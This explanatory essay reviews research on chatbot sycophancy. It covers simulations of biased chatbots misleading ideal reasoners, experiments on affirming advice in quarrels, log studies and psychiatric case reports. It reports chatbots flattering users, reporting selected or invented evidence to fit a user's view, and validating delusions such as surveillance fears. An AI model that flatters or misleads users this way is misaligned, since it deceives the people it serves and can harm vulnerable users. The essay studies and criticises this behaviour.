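| Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Each reply multiplies the odds by | How sure she should be after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 98% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |

If ChatGPT would have agreed with her whatever had happened, its replies are not evidence, and she should still be 60% sure. The replies are also not independent, since they all come from one model that has only her account. Even if the first reply justified doubling her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, the other four might only repeat it, in which case they should not make her any more confident.

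Anna may not know how readily ChatGPT agrees with users, so she could make this mistake even if she had no wish to be right. It would look more like self-deception if she did know, and if she would have dismissed the same five replies had they supported her sister.

### A perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who never makes an error in this arithmetic. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and she starts at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

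1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. When the user happened to lean toward one opinion, the chatbot gave replies that supported it, which made her more likely to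 voice it again. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a sycophantic chatbot could still choose which of two true headlines to report. For example, it could report a child's severe allergic reaction and omit a study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

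This user reasons ideally except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She reached false conclusions far less often than the first user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she recognised the sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot that told her only selected truths misled her more often than one that made things up, because the selection was harder to detect.

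The informed user's risk has to be small, because a standard result in probability limits how often a perfect reasoner can be misled. If she starts at 50%, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one case in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate would affect many of a billion users. Their simulated user also has no source of information besides the chatbot, whereas Anna can phone her sister.

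The simulated user has no wish for vaccines to be dangerous, yet she can become convinced that they are. This complicates the claim about self-deception, because a real person who becomes sure of something false after talking with a sycophantic chatbot didn't necessarily want to believe it.

### Advice about quarrels

The best-known experiments on real people concern disputes like Anna's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

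The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

| Experiment | Rated themselves more in the right by | Less willing to make amends by |
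|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone (804 people) | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | 43% | 21% |
| Their own dispute, in a live chat (800 people) | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who received endorsement with people who received criticism. In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. People still rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted the model that gave them more. Some described that model as "objective" or "fair".

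The effect was about as strong when participants thought a person had written the reply. A friend who always took Anna's side could presumably mislead her just as much, but a chatbot is easier to reach late at night.

If self-deception explained these results, the effect should be strongest among people who most want to be in the right. But it was weakest in the live chat, where participants discussed their own behaviour, and about twice as strong for imagined quarrels. The experiments differed in other ways, and people may be harder to sway about their own quarrels because they know far more about them. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that wanting to be right drives the effect. None of the experiments varied how much participants wanted to be right, whereas Kunda's caffeine study in effect did.

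### Flattery compared with neutral advice

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is unclear whether the endorsing chatbot made people surer of themselves or the critical one made them less sure.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions, on topics chosen because blind approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make one chatbot neutral, the researchers used a second model to strip affirming language from its replies. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain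 than people with the neutral one. They were no less humble about what they knew. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not lead people to blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

Much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people less certain. That would still matter to Anna, since she gets no criticism when ChatGPT agrees with her. But it would mean that sycophancy fails to correct her rather than leading her further from the truth.

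The trial did find a less direct risk. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), and they had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI. If Anna talks to her sister less, she hears less from the person best placed to tell her what really happened at lunch.

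Evidence on politics and self-image is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. They concluded that sycophantic chatbots may make people's attitudes more extreme and leave them overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants also came to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. A short chat can't have made them better people, so unless they had underrated themselves before, the change moved them towards excessive self-trust.

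But Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in those experiments did not change political attitudes, though models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to compare themselves with the average person. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher than those who used the neutral one.

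Talking with a chatbot may raise people's confidence whether or not it flatters them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots that had one of four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the personas.

Unlike most of the other experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's included a group that made the same decisions without a chatbot. The chatbot's advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected it to push them further apart. The advice was biased toward each participant's leaning, but more than a third of the considerations went against it, and people became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct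 answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people's decisions together less, but still left them no further apart than they were without a chatbot.

That is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but less so about Anna. Some of the experiment's tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings, gave participants little reason to prefer one answer. The results were similar for moral decisions, such as how much money to share, but no participant had to judge whether they had behaved badly towards someone they love.

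### Records of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. A severe case might be a chatbot confirming a delusion about a government plot. People also rated a sample, and the larger model's ratings were within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time.

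They found severe potential for distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for instance by acting on it. When they also counted moderate cases and conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle but under 1% for software development.

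Claude most often distorted users' view of reality by validating what they already believed, and rarely by fabricating things. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, as in Anna's case. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, so their claims grew as the conversation went on. In some conversations, users presented everyday coincidences as proof of surveillance, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

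Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it were rated lower. Unlike users who regret acting on advice, users who adopt a false belief usually don't know that anything went wrong.

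These users may have been deceiving themselves. Asking repeatedly for agreement looks like selective evidence-gathering, as in Osler's break-up example. But a user who asks "am I crazy?" may be honestly testing a fear, and a transcript doesn't show which of these the user is doing. The rating model was also given only one conversation at a time, which often wasn't enough to establish whether a partner really was manipulative or whether the user later changed their mind.

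Other researchers have studied people known to have developed delusions while using chatbots. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, for example by telling one that an idea could be worth billions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. This is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo their users. However, these logs come from conversations that went badly, so they can't show how often similar flattery does no harm.

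### Whether newer models flatter less

Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion or other loss of control rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The sharpest rise came around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, because it was gradual and the people who gave ratings may have changed. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, for instance.

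Conlon and Schwardmann made a cleaner comparison by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. However, they looked only at first replies, and the worst conversations deteriorate as they go on.

Companies may have less reason to increase flattery than critics suppose. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging ones. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like some agreement but dislike too much. Companies would then have little reason to make their chatbots more or less agreeable.

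### Delusions in the clinic

In psychosis, a person loses contact with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. Journalists and some psychiatrists use the term "AI psychosis", though *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that it is not a formal diagnosis. In the typical reported case, someone starts with practical questions, moves on to personal ones, and gradually loses touch with reality as the chatbot agrees with them. The Human Line Project has counted almost 300 such cases, according to Chandra and colleagues. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

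Doctors have begun to publish more detailed case reports, and most include another possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode. The patient in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) was 19 and already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever and confusion after a week without sleep.

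*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who had no psychiatric history and did not misuse drugs. Her case is a better candidate for one that a chatbot helped to cause, but several other sources of stress had built up beforehand.

Chatbots have more than a billion users, so many people would have a first episode of psychosis while using one even if chatbots had no effect. Heavy use before an episode can also be a result of the illness, because someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, avoid friends and spend the night typing. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. That is plausible, and it would explain why so few users are affected. Testing it would require comparing vulnerable people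 who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't.

A delusion is also poor evidence of self-deception. Mele's conditions describe a person whose desires bias otherwise sound judgement, but many delusions, such as a belief that one is being watched, are frightening rather than welcome.

### The Chail case

The court record of Jaswant Singh Chail's attempt to kill the Queen gives a more exact order of events than most case reports. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, bought his crossbow on 9 November, and joined Replika on 2 December. The chatbot, which he called Sarai, therefore can't have given him the idea.

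Sarai may have strengthened Chail's resolve. When he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December it reassured him that he could act earlier than planned. But Sarai may also have helped to stop the attack. It had told him that his purpose was to live, and Chail later told the police that he gave himself up at Windsor Castle because he remembered those words.

Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought Chail was psychotic at the time. The third disagreed, noting that Chail could still recognise that he was talking to an AI. On 18 December he had asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard found that Chail had tested reality in this way but not accepted the results, and that by Christmas Day he was psychotic.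 He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in hospital, and held him significantly responsible because Chail had formed the plan before he became ill.
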